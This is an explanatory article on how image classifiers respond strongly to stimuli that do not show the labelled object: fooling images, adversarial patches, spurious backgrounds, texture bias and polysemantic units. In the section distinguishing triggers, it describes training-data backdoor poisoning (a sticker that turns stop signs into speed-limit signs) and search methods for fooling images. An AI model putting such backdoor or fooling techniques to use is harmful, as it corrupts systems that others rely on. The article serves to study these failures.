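# Non-target triggering of learned features in image classifiers, including adversarial patches

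## What non-target triggering is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "toaster". Since about 2012, most image classifiers have been neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers in the network until its outputs agree with the labels on a large set of photographs. In the process, the network learns to represent properties of its input, called features, which may not correspond to the objects the labels name. Non-target triggering occurs when something such as a texture, a background, a printed word or a specially optimised sticker strongly activates the features for a class, although the picture shows no member of that class. The stimulus responsible is called a non-target trigger.

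The research literature has no single term for non-target triggering. Papers describe cases of it as "fooling images", "rubbish class" inputs, spurious cues (properties that predict a label in the training data but are not part of what the label names) and adversarial patches (visible, bounded image regions optimised to change the prediction).

### From pixels to a label

A picture enters the network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the computation that follows as one formula, repeated layer by layer:

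$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ holds the outputs of the previous layer, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers learned in training, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function applied to each entry separately. A unit is a single neuron or channel in a layer, and its activation is its output for a given picture. In a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from only a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, and all neurons in the same channel share weights, so a channel applies the same detector across the whole picture.

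At the end the network computes one score per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations plus a constant. A feature supports a class if activating it raises that class's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They always sum to 1 over the classes on the list. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of the experiments below, has 1,000 classes in its usual version. A network trained on it has to divide 100% among those classes even when the picture shows none of them. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) attribute some confident errors on meaningless images to this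 closed list. They propose a replacement layer called OpenMax, which estimates the probability that an input belongs to no known class. It rejected meaningless images better than a simple cut-off on the softmax probability.

The closed list of classes explains why the network gives some answer, but not why it gives that answer with 99% confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes the ideal output for an input that belongs to no class as a nearly uniform distribution, which over 1,000 classes means about 0.1% each. For one class to reach 99%, its logit has to be much higher than all the others, and something in the image has to cause that difference.

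Take a photograph of a banana that gives the banana class a logit of 10 and the toaster class a logit of 3, and suppose the other classes score low enough to ignore. The gap is 7, so the odds are $e^7$, or about 1,097 to 1, and banana gets 99.9%. Now add a stimulus that activates one unit more strongly, by 8, where that unit feeds the toaster logit with weight 1.5 and the banana logit with weight 0. The toaster logit rises by 12, to 15. The odds are now $e^5$, about 148 to 1, in favour of toaster, which gets 99.3%. Banana has dropped from 99.9% to 0.7% while its logit stayed at 10. The evidence for banana is all still there. (A real sticker would usually also cover or disturb something, so the banana logit would move a bit.)

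Something close to this happens in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Text laid over an object can make CLIP give the caption for the written word a higher probability than the caption for the object. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) examines a picture of an apple labelled "iPod" using a decoder, a second network that turns CLIP's internal representation of a picture back into pictures. The caption "Granny Smith" had a probability near zero and "iPod" a very high one, but the decoder still produced apples and never produced an iPod. This is evidence about the representation as a whole and not a logit reading, but it fits the arithmetic above because the apple lost its share of the probability and still stayed in the representation.

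### Two conditions

A stimulus is a non-target trigger for a class when both of these hold:

- **Absence.** The picture does not show the object that the class names.
- **Strength.** A feature that supports the class responds to the stimulus about as strongly as it responds to real examples of the class, or more strongly.

The definition concerns a feature's response, so a wrong label is neither necessary nor sufficient for non-target triggering. Suppose real toasters typically give a toaster logit of about 8, and a picture of a banana has a banana logit of 10 and a toaster logit of 3. A stimulus that raises the toaster logit to 8 through a toaster feature meets both conditions, but banana keeps 88% of the probability and the label does not change. If instead a smear on the lens lowers the banana logit to 2 and leaves the toaster logit at 3, the label changes to toaster, with 73% of the probability,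 even though the picture contains no trigger. Checking whether a response is strong enough therefore requires comparing it with responses to real examples.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave an early demonstration of non-target triggering in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They evolved pictures against AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, without using any photographs in the evolution itself. Their algorithm stores the best picture so far for each of the 1,000 classes. At every step it randomly mutates a stored picture and runs the result through the network. The mutant replaces the stored picture for any class in which it gets a higher probability.

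"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" used an evolutionary algorithm with two image encodings. In one, every pixel starts as random noise and mutates independently. In the other, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tends to produce symmetrical, repeating patterns. After 20,000 generations, images from the pixel encoding had a median confidence of 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or above. Images from the pattern encoding had a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The median was 86.7% for real validation photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and 60.3% for all validation photographs. A third method, gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the chosen class's probability, produced mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99% confidence.

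Nguyen and colleagues got images containing fragments of the class rather than the recognisable pictures they had hoped for, such as blue water and orange for a starfish, red stitching on white for a baseball, and a grid of buttons for a remote control. Many images repeated one motif, and in many of these, deleting some of the copies slightly lowered the classifier's confidence, as one would expect if each copy adds a little to a weighted sum.

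These figures are probabilities, however, and the strength condition asks about features. A high probability could in principle come from one middling logit among very low ones. The reverse can happen too. Dog and cat classes resisted the evolved patterns, and one explanation that Nguyen and colleagues offer is that ImageNet has so many of them: an image has to score high for Japanese spaniel and low for Blenheim spaniel, which is hard if both classes draw on the same features. A dog feature could be firing at full strength there while no single breed gets much confidence. (Their other explanation is that the network had seen more dogs and cats and so overfitted them less.)

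The effect also occurs in networks newer than AlexNet. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both experiments and added ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network from 2016, and ViT-B/16, a transformer from 2020. They also tried a much cruder attack of their own, also called SPOOF. It starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change only if the target class's probability goes up. The table gives median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

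| Network | Evolved patterns, original budget | Evolved pixels, 50,000 queries per class | SPOOF, 50,000 queries per class | Pixels SPOOF changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 99.91% | 96.85% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 79.51% | 98.02% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 99.49% | 99.61% | 3.62% |

The 2014 figure for evolved pixels was low because the search was short. With about 8,000 queries per class, Gupta and colleagues got a median confidence of 25.89% on AlexNet, close to the original figure, and with 50,000 they got 99.91%. Some classes were more resistant than the medians suggest, and SPOOF's mean confidence was 75% on AlexNet and 80% on ResNet-50, compared with 99% on the transformer. None of the three architectures is recent, so the largest current vision models may behave differently. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*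 (2023) describes a related search for CLIP's ViT-L/14 models. It evolves the short codes from which a pretrained network generates pictures, and scores each picture by how closely CLIP matches it to a caption.

Both teams also tested the closed-list explanation directly by giving the network a "none of these" answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new ImageNet network with 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, and the median confidence of freshly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same method failed on handwritten digits through 15 rounds. Gupta and colleagues found much less benefit on ImageNet. When SPOOF was allowed three times as many queries, it again reached between 97% and 99.99% on all three networks. But they retrained only the final layer, so the features could not change. This makes it a weaker test of retraining than Nguyen and colleagues' 2014 test, though it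 does suggest that adding a label without changing the features helps little.

### What it is not

The simplest case that can be mistaken for non-target triggering is an ambiguous label. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. If the correct label is "banana" and a network outputs "notebook", a benchmark counts an error, but the notebook is in the picture, so the absence condition for non-target triggering isn't met. They point out that images often contain several items while only one label counts as true, so training rewards a network for picking out the most salient item. They think their toaster patch exploits this.

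A small-perturbation adversarial example is an image changed slightly at many pixels, usually imperceptibly, so that the classifier errs. The attacker starts from a particular picture, say of a lion, and looks for the version that maximises the probability of "library" while no pixel value changes by more than some small $\varepsilon$. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) says that "adversarial" has no precise definition, and uses a separate name for fooling images. The altered picture shows no library, so if the perturbation works by driving up library features, it meets both conditions. However, a person looking at the picture sees only a lion, whereas a sticker or a patterned background is a visible part of the scene. Other perturbations work by suppressing the true class, and those fail the strength condition. Much of the work on defences developed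 around small perturbations, including adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs optimised to make its current version fail, each paired with its correct label.

A backdoor trigger is harder to distinguish from non-target triggering by observation. Gu and colleagues simulated a malicious contractor who trains a network for someone else. They added altered examples to the training set, and the resulting traffic-sign detector classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a chosen sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the backdoor. The sticker isn't a speed-limit sign but produces the response to one, so it technically meets both conditions.

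Gu and colleagues distinguish backdoors, which an attacker puts into a model, from ordinary adversarial inputs, which they describe as bugs in non-malicious models. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes the two by what the attacker must control, which for backdoor poisoning is both the training data and the test inputs. A trigger's appearance doesn't show which kind it is. Doan, Xue and colleagues note in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems* that a backdoor attacker can pick any object as the trigger, such as a flower, because the network will learn to respond to it. They then searched for and found flower-like patches that work on networks nobody had tampered with. Non-target triggering, as used here, includes these patches but not the Post-it note, because only the patches reveal anything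 about the features that honest training produces.

### A pasted toaster and a printed car

If someone pastes a photograph of a toaster into a kitchen scene without one and the network outputs "toaster", the photograph is an ordinary target, so this does not count as non-target triggering. Every ImageNet example is itself a photograph, so the label "toaster" can only mean that the picture depicts a toaster. The pasted photograph meets that condition as well as any training image does. This is why Brown and colleagues could use a toaster picture as the control for their patch. The picture changed the prediction far less often than the patch did.

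For other systems the label means something stricter. According to NIST, the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including people presenting images or videos of somebody else. If the system is shown a photograph of Alice, "Alice" is the right answer for a program that sorts pictures by who is in them, but the wrong answer for one that has to establish that Alice is at the camera. The absence condition can't be applied until someone specifies whether the label means that the target is depicted or that it is physically present.

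A car printed on a mug is a harder case. If the print is a photograph, the picture depicts both a car and a mug, so "car" is an ambiguous-label case even though most people would answer "mug". But the print could also be an outline, a few curved strokes, or the letters C-A-R, and at some point in that series the car is no longer depicted. One workable test is to ask people who don't know the class what they see. Nguyen and colleagues looked at pictures from PicBreeder, a website where visitors breed abstract patterns by selecting the ones they like. Visitors had named some of these after objects, and AlexNet's top guess was often related to the name. Those pictures count as depictions under this test, but the evolved starfish, made with the same encoding, does not, because nobody would call it a starfish unprompted.

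People do recognise some of the evolved images when they are told the class name first, so a survey that supplied the name would count fewer triggers than one that didn't. Supplying the name doesn't change the result for the letters, because people read the word without seeing a car either way. If a car feature responds to the word as it does to cars, the word is a trigger.

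## Textures, backgrounds and companion objects

Many non-target triggers arise without an attacker. A classifier learns them from ordinary photographs, because training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, and the label does not specify which part of the picture it refers to.

The last layer shows how this reward works. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Let $w_{cj}$ be the weight from unit $j$, with activation $a_j$, to the logit of class $c$. Then

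$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{cj}} = (p_c - t_c)\,a_j$$

where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Each training step moves the weight a little in the opposite direction. Suppose unit $j$ responds to bird feeders, and the network gives "hummingbird" 60% for a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder. The step then raises the weight from the feeder unit to the hummingbird logit by an amount proportional to $0.4\,a_j$. The formula has no term for whether the feeder is part of the bird.

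Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found that hummingbird feeders in the ImageNet training set appear only in pictures labelled "hummingbird". About 15% of the hummingbird pictures show the feeder and another 15% show part of it. During training, only a picture of a feeder with a different label would reduce the weight a network gives to feeders when predicting "hummingbird". The test pictures come from the same collection, so learning the feeder doesn't lower the network's test accuracy and may raise it.

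The formula also suggests why a network might learn an easy cue and little else. Once that cue has brought $p_y$ close to 1, the factor in brackets is close to 0, so the harder cues get almost no further training.

### Texture against shape

A texture is a surface pattern whose statistics stay about the same from place to place, such as fur or elephant skin. Elephant skin belongs to elephants, so it isn't a spurious cue in the way a feeder is, but it can become a non-target trigger when it appears on something else.

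Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks), made pictures in which this happens. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 composites, such as a cat with elephant skin. They kept only source pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly, so each network could recognise the object and the texture separately. Ten people and the four networks then assigned each composite to one of the 16 categories.

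The score is called shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape's category, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number that match the texture's category. A score below 50% means a texture bias, a tendency to follow surface pattern over shape when the two point to different classes. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2% (GoogLeNet and VGG-16 are convolutional networks from 2014).

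The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, so ResNet-50 named the texture in 77.9% of the pictures where it named one of the two cues, not of all pictures. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the composites seemed hard for both people and networks.

For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant", compared with 81.4% for a close-up of the skin alone. The composite does not show an elephant, so it meets the absence condition. Other categories are less clear. Bottles, for example, have no surface pattern of their own, so the "bottle texture" is a photograph of many bottles side by side. If some are still recognisable after the repainting, "bottle" correctly describes part of the picture, and the case is closer to an ambiguous label than to a non-target trigger.

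In one control by Geirhos and colleagues, people told to ignore the shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias, so the human result doesn't depend on neutral instructions. In another, they cut textures out along an object's outline instead of using style transfer, and the networks' texture bias became less pronounced, so the size of the bias depends partly on how the composites are made. They attribute the networks' texture bias to the training data, because a ResNet-50 with the same architecture reached a shape bias of 81% when trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in random painting styles.

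### How much a small region can tell

A network could classify pictures by texture alone only if small regions carried a lot of information about the label. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how much information they carry. They altered ResNet-50 so that each unit in its last convolutional layer receives input from only a small square of pixels, and called the result a BagNet. A BagNet computes class scores for each square separately, averages them over the picture and applies the softmax function. The average is the same wherever the squares are, so the network can't use the fact that a bicycle's saddle is above its wheels, and a picture of five loose wheels could give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

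Using squares of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the area of a 224-by-224 picture, the network had the correct label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. The unaltered ResNet-50 scored 92.9% on this measure in tests by Geirhos and colleagues.

Because a BagNet's score is a plain average, Brendel and Bethge could check which squares contributed most. The network often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, since people in tench photographs typically hold the fish up. It identified book jackets mainly by their text, and so confused them with T-shirts and websites. Both the BagNet and VGG-16 classified a picture labelled "cleaver" as "granny smith" because of pieces of green cucumber, whose edges look like an apple's when seen through a small window.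 As far as the labels can show, these are natural examples of non-target triggering. Fingers and letters are small shapes, so the evidence from BagNets concerns *local* cues in general, not only textures. Brendel and Bethge also found that the BagNets ignored some backgrounds, such as the forest behind a deer.

Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks classify from small squares of an image, as BagNets do. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when a texture-synthesis algorithm scrambled the layout of each picture but kept the local patterns. The algorithm does not work on ResNets, so this result covers only one family of networks. They also masked regions of a picture, first separately and then together. For a BagNet, the joint effect on the logit equals the sum of the separate effects if the regions are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to this for regions more than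 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between regions. This suggests that the better networks of the time already used larger structures than a BagNet can.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict test on several grounds. The "texture" in a composite also includes colour and small pieces of shape. Style transfer applies it to the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the shape does. People in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. This last objection affects only the human score, while the other two apply to the networks.

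Their alternative is to damage one cue in an ordinary picture and measure how much accuracy is left:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

With 1,000 classes, chance accuracy is 0.1%, so this is nearly the ratio of the two accuracies. A bilateral filter suppresses texture by smoothing fine detail while mostly keeping strong edges. Dividing the image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffling the tiles suppresses local shape, while shuffling a 3-by-3 grid disrupts only global shape. Converting the image to greyscale removes colour.

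A ResNet-50 tested on the 1,000 ImageNet classes had a mean relative accuracy of 0.62 without texture and 0.24 without local shape. By this measure, it relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the classes. It relied unusually little on local shape for classes such as corn, zebra, spider's web, stone wall and guacamole.

Burgert and colleagues also ran a smaller test on 800 pictures from 16 categories, with 20 people for comparison. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that splits a picture into patches and passes information among all of them.

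| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| CLIP, ViT version | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The two ResNet-50 rows share an architecture, but the modern training recipe, which alters the training images in more varied ways and runs longer, more than doubled the accuracy that remains after the 6-by-6 shuffle. So the architecture doesn't determine the heavy reliance on local shape either.

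### Whether the two results conflict

A forced-choice test measures which of two conflicting cues determines a network's classification. Removing a cue measures whether the network can still classify the image from what remains. The same network can appear to rely on a cue in one test but not in the other, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose a cat's shape adds 5 to the cat logit, a texture adds 10 times the fraction of the picture it covers to the logit of its own class, and the strongest rival class has a logit of 4. In an ordinary photograph the cat fills 30% of the frame, so its fur adds 3 and the cat logit is 8. Smoothing away the fur lowers the cat logit to 5, which is still above the rival's 4, but scrambling the shape lowers it to 3, and the network misclassifies the picture. Removing each cue in turn therefore suggests that the network depends on shape and can do without texture.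 If style transfer instead covers the whole frame with elephant skin, the elephant logit is 10 and the cat logit is 5, so the network answers "elephant" and looks texture-biased.

So the measurements don't contradict each other, but the interpretations partly do. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the original experiment may have picked up a reliance on local shape and not a texture bias. The tile sizes give this some support. On a 224-pixel picture, the tiles of a 3-by-3 grid are about 75 pixels wide and those of a 6-by-6 grid about 37. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with the larger tiles and 28% with the smaller ones, so much of what it needs seems to be too big for the small tiles and small enough for the large ones. A texture photograph made of whole bottles can contain plenty of structure of that size. "Texture" in one study and "local shape" in the other may then be overlapping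 names for the same patterns. (This doesn't contradict the BagNet results, since most 33-pixel squares would straddle a border between 37-pixel tiles and get scrambled too.)

The figures 0.62 and 0.24 are also hard to compare directly, because the two treatments differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape signal. A stronger filter might have reduced accuracy further. However, they repeated the comparison on several datasets with Gaussian blur, which removes more texture but also more shape, and reported broadly the same pattern. In another test, pretrained networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

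Shuffling also creates artificial edges in the picture. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the tile borders onto pictures without moving the tiles. The borders accounted for much of the damage, but not all of it. With an 8-by-8 grid, the borders alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 0.54, while shuffling reduced it to 0.07. With a 4-by-4 grid, the figures were 0.81 and 0.55.

The removal study makes it hard to argue that ImageNet networks rely mainly on texture. It provides much less evidence about non-target triggering, because a cue the network doesn't need when the object is present may still be enough to produce the class when the object is absent, like the elephant skin in the example. In the same study, reliance also varied with subject matter. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended heavily on texture, while those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

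### Noise on the background: Salient ImageNet

Backgrounds and companion objects are the clearer cases of spurious cues, because they are not part of the object. A familiar example is a network that recognises cows on grass but fails on cows at the beach. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined individual units in the last layer before the logits to find such cues in ImageNet without guessing them in advance. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because people find the units of such networks easier to interpret.

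For each class, they took the mean activation of every unit over pictures that the network assigned to the class, and multiplied it by the unit's weight to the class's logit. The five units with the largest products contribute most to the class on average. Five crowd workers then looked at each unit's most activating pictures, with heatmaps, and decided whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Across 232 classes and 1,160 units, the majority judged 160 units to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. The sample includes the classes on which networks do best and worst, so the share of 93 in 232 doesn't apply to ImageNet as a whole.

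Singla and Feizi then tested whether ordinary networks use the same cues. They added noise to the region that a unit responds to and measured the drop in accuracy. They chose mild noise over black boxes because a network that has never seen black boxes might fail because of the boxes themselves. In the most striking class, "drake" (the male duck), a standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the clean pictures correctly. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any region of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, the drop from some spurious region exceeded the drop from some region of the object by at least 20%. Averaged over classes, the accuracy of four standard networks fell about as much from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the objects.

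However, the duck is in the picture throughout. The experiment shows that disturbing the water can stop a network from recognising a drake, but not that water without a duck leads the network to predict "drake". It is a removal test, like the one by Burgert and colleagues, but it is incomplete because the noise leaves the water visible.

### The cue without the object: Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues make this criticism of the noise experiments and test the missing condition. They call a spurious cue *harmful* if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. This is close to the definition of a non-target trigger, but it is based on the predicted label rather than a feature's response.

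"Spurious Features Everywhere" distinguishes two ways a harmful cue can cause errors. In a "spurious class extension", the network assigns a class to pictures that show only the cue, such as labelling a feeder with no bird "hummingbird". A "spurious shared feature" appears with two classes but is more common in one of them. Water jets appear more often with fireboats than with fountains, so the network labels many fountains "fireboat". The same cue can cause both kinds of error. For example, networks also label some photographs of bees on a hummingbird feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is one of the available classes.

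Their search uses combinations of units instead of single ones. For class $k$, let $a(x)$ be the last layer's activations for picture $x$ and $w_k$ the weights to the class's logit. Multiplying the two entry by entry gives

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot a(x)$$

which lists how much each unit adds to the logit. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these lists vary most among the training pictures of the class. The logit can be rewritten exactly as a sum over those directions,

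$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

where $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of direction $l$. A cue that appears in only some of a class's pictures, like the feeder, makes those pictures differ from the rest and so tends to get a direction of its own. For "hummingbird", the feeder was the second direction. When Neuhaus and colleagues looked instead at the five most important single units of a similar network, the units picked out overlapping groups of pictures and missed the feeder.

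For each class, a person reviewed ten directions. For each direction, they were shown the training pictures where its contribution was highest, and a synthetic picture optimised from a grey image to increase that contribution. They marked the direction as spurious if the pictures consistently showed something other than the object. Reviewing all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious cues in 233 classes remained.

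To test whether the cues alone trigger a class, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ and looked for ones that contained the cue but not the object. They found photographs that four different networks all assigned to the missing object's class. The labels included "freight car" for graffiti and "koala" for eucalyptus plants. Many of the "hummingbird" results were red flowers, which fits, since parts of the feeders imitate flowers. OpenImages has few feeders, so they searched Flickr for more photographs of them.

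From these searches they built a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it contained the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four networks predicted the absent object's class.

They score a network by the area under the curve, or AUC. For hummingbirds, this is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen real test picture a higher hummingbird probability than a randomly chosen cue-only picture. A network that ignores the cue should score close to 1, and one that can't tell the two groups apart scores 0.5. The AUC therefore compares cue-only pictures with real examples, as the strength condition requires, but it uses class probabilities rather than feature responses. The table gives the mean AUC over the 100 classes for some of the networks tested.

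| Network | Training pictures | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 0.917 |
| ViT-L/14, based on CLIP | LAION-2B, a collection of captioned pictures | 0.912 |

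The larger ImageNet has about 21,000 classes, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Its training pictures therefore include feeders with a label other than "hummingbird", as the gradient formula requires. The scores go up, but at an AUC of 0.917 a cue-only picture still outranks a real example in about 8% of pairs. Some classes remain much worse than the mean, notably "flagpole", where the cue is US flags, and "bookshop", where it is storefronts.

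The dataset contains only photographs that had already misled at least two networks, so it can't be used to estimate how often networks label a random photograph of a feeder "hummingbird". The adversarially trained ResNet-50 comes last partly because its own features were used to rank the candidates. But the central result doesn't depend on the scores. Thousands of real, unaltered photographs show a cue without its object, and at least two networks still give each one the object's label. Cues found with one network also mislead networks with other architectures, so Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly in the training pictures.

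### Transformers and vision-language models

Results for vision transformers vary by test. On cue-only photographs, the ViT-B trained on standard ImageNet did somewhat better than the convolutional ConvNeXt-L, but the gap nearly disappeared after pre-training on the larger collection. In the suppression test, an ordinary ViT performed about the same as the ResNet-50 trained by the modern recipe, and CLIP's results were the closest to people's of all the networks tested.

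Neural networks do less well on cue-conflict composites. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) say that networks typically have a shape bias between 0.2 and 0.4, whatever their architecture or training data. All the vision transformers and vision-language models (which take pictures together with text) that they tested scored below a ResNet-50 they had trained on pictures degraded to imitate how infants' vision develops. CLIP can be nearly human under suppression while models of its kind still fall short on composites, for the same reason as in the cat and elephant example.

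Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which parts of a scene are arranged to form one of 16 abstract shapes. GPT-4o named the shape in 15.2% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%, although the prompt told them to look for it. A large vision transformer named it in 17.1%. The networks without the special training named the scene in about 60% of cases. These answers aren't non-target responses, because the scene is in the picture, but they show that local content can lead networks to miss a shape that people recognise easily. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their makers have since released several newer generations, so the percentages may not describe current systems.

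*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) analyses transformers with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a layer's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. People annotated about 6,600 of these features across all layers of a standard ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. Early layers mostly had features for colours, lines and corners, and later layers had more features for objects and their parts. By tracing which features contribute to a class's logit, the researchers found spurious correlations in ImageNet classifiers and reduced them by editing features by hand. At least some spurious cues in these transformers therefore have identifiable features of their own, as the feeder did in the convolutional network.

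## Units that respond to several unrelated things

Some units respond to images that seem unrelated, such as cats and cars, which makes them harder to describe than a unit that responds only to hummingbird feeders. If such a unit raises the classifier's score for a class, that class may have triggers that are hard to guess from its name.

Seemingly unrelated pictures that activate the same unit often share a part. A unit for wheels responds to cars, bicycles and wheelbarrows because they all have wheels. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe how InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) combines units for wheels and windows into a unit for cars. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a similar feature in a transformer, which responds to the foreheads of various animals. The wheel unit responds to only one thing, although a loose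 wheel can still be a non-target trigger for "car".

A unit can also respond to one concept in several forms, such as a photograph of a spider, a drawing of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". These share no visible part, but a person can easily say what connects them. A polysemantic unit, by contrast, responds to several things with no evident connection, though there may be one that nobody has found.

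### The cat and car unit

Unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, the best-known polysemantic unit, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

A unit's dataset examples are the photographs in a large collection that activate it most strongly. For 4e:55 they include both cats and cars, but this alone doesn't show that the unit is polysemantic. It might respond only to two bright spots side by side, which could be a cat's eyes or a pair of headlights.

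Feature visualisation can test whether the unit responds only to paired bright spots. It synthesises an image by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation, so whatever appears in the image helped to activate the unit. If the unit responded only to bright spots, the images should contain little else. Olah and colleagues instead got cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. The images showed coherent, whole cat heads and car parts with chrome and corners, which a detector for bright spots would not need.

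The synthetic images are good evidence against a shared detail like the headlights, but weaker evidence against a shared property that people have no word for, since nobody would recognise it in the image. They also don't rule out further triggers. Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1's curve detectors in seven different ways and still allow that some rare other stimulus might activate the units.

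Unit 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, but it doesn't usually cause a cat to be labeled "car". Later layers combine its output with that of other units, and a cat doesn't activate the units for wheels and windows. Polysemantic units like this one are more of a problem for tracing what the network does. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. One proposed cause of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

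*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that vision transformers are more polysemantic than convolutional networks. In blind ratings, the researchers and a separate group of 16 non-experts both found sparse-autoencoder features easier to interpret than raw units in every layer.

### One concept in several forms

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for concept units in the last convolutional layer of four versions of CLIP, mainly an enlarged ResNet-50. They tested the units with dataset examples, synthetic images and pictures of English words, and recorded which words activated each unit most.

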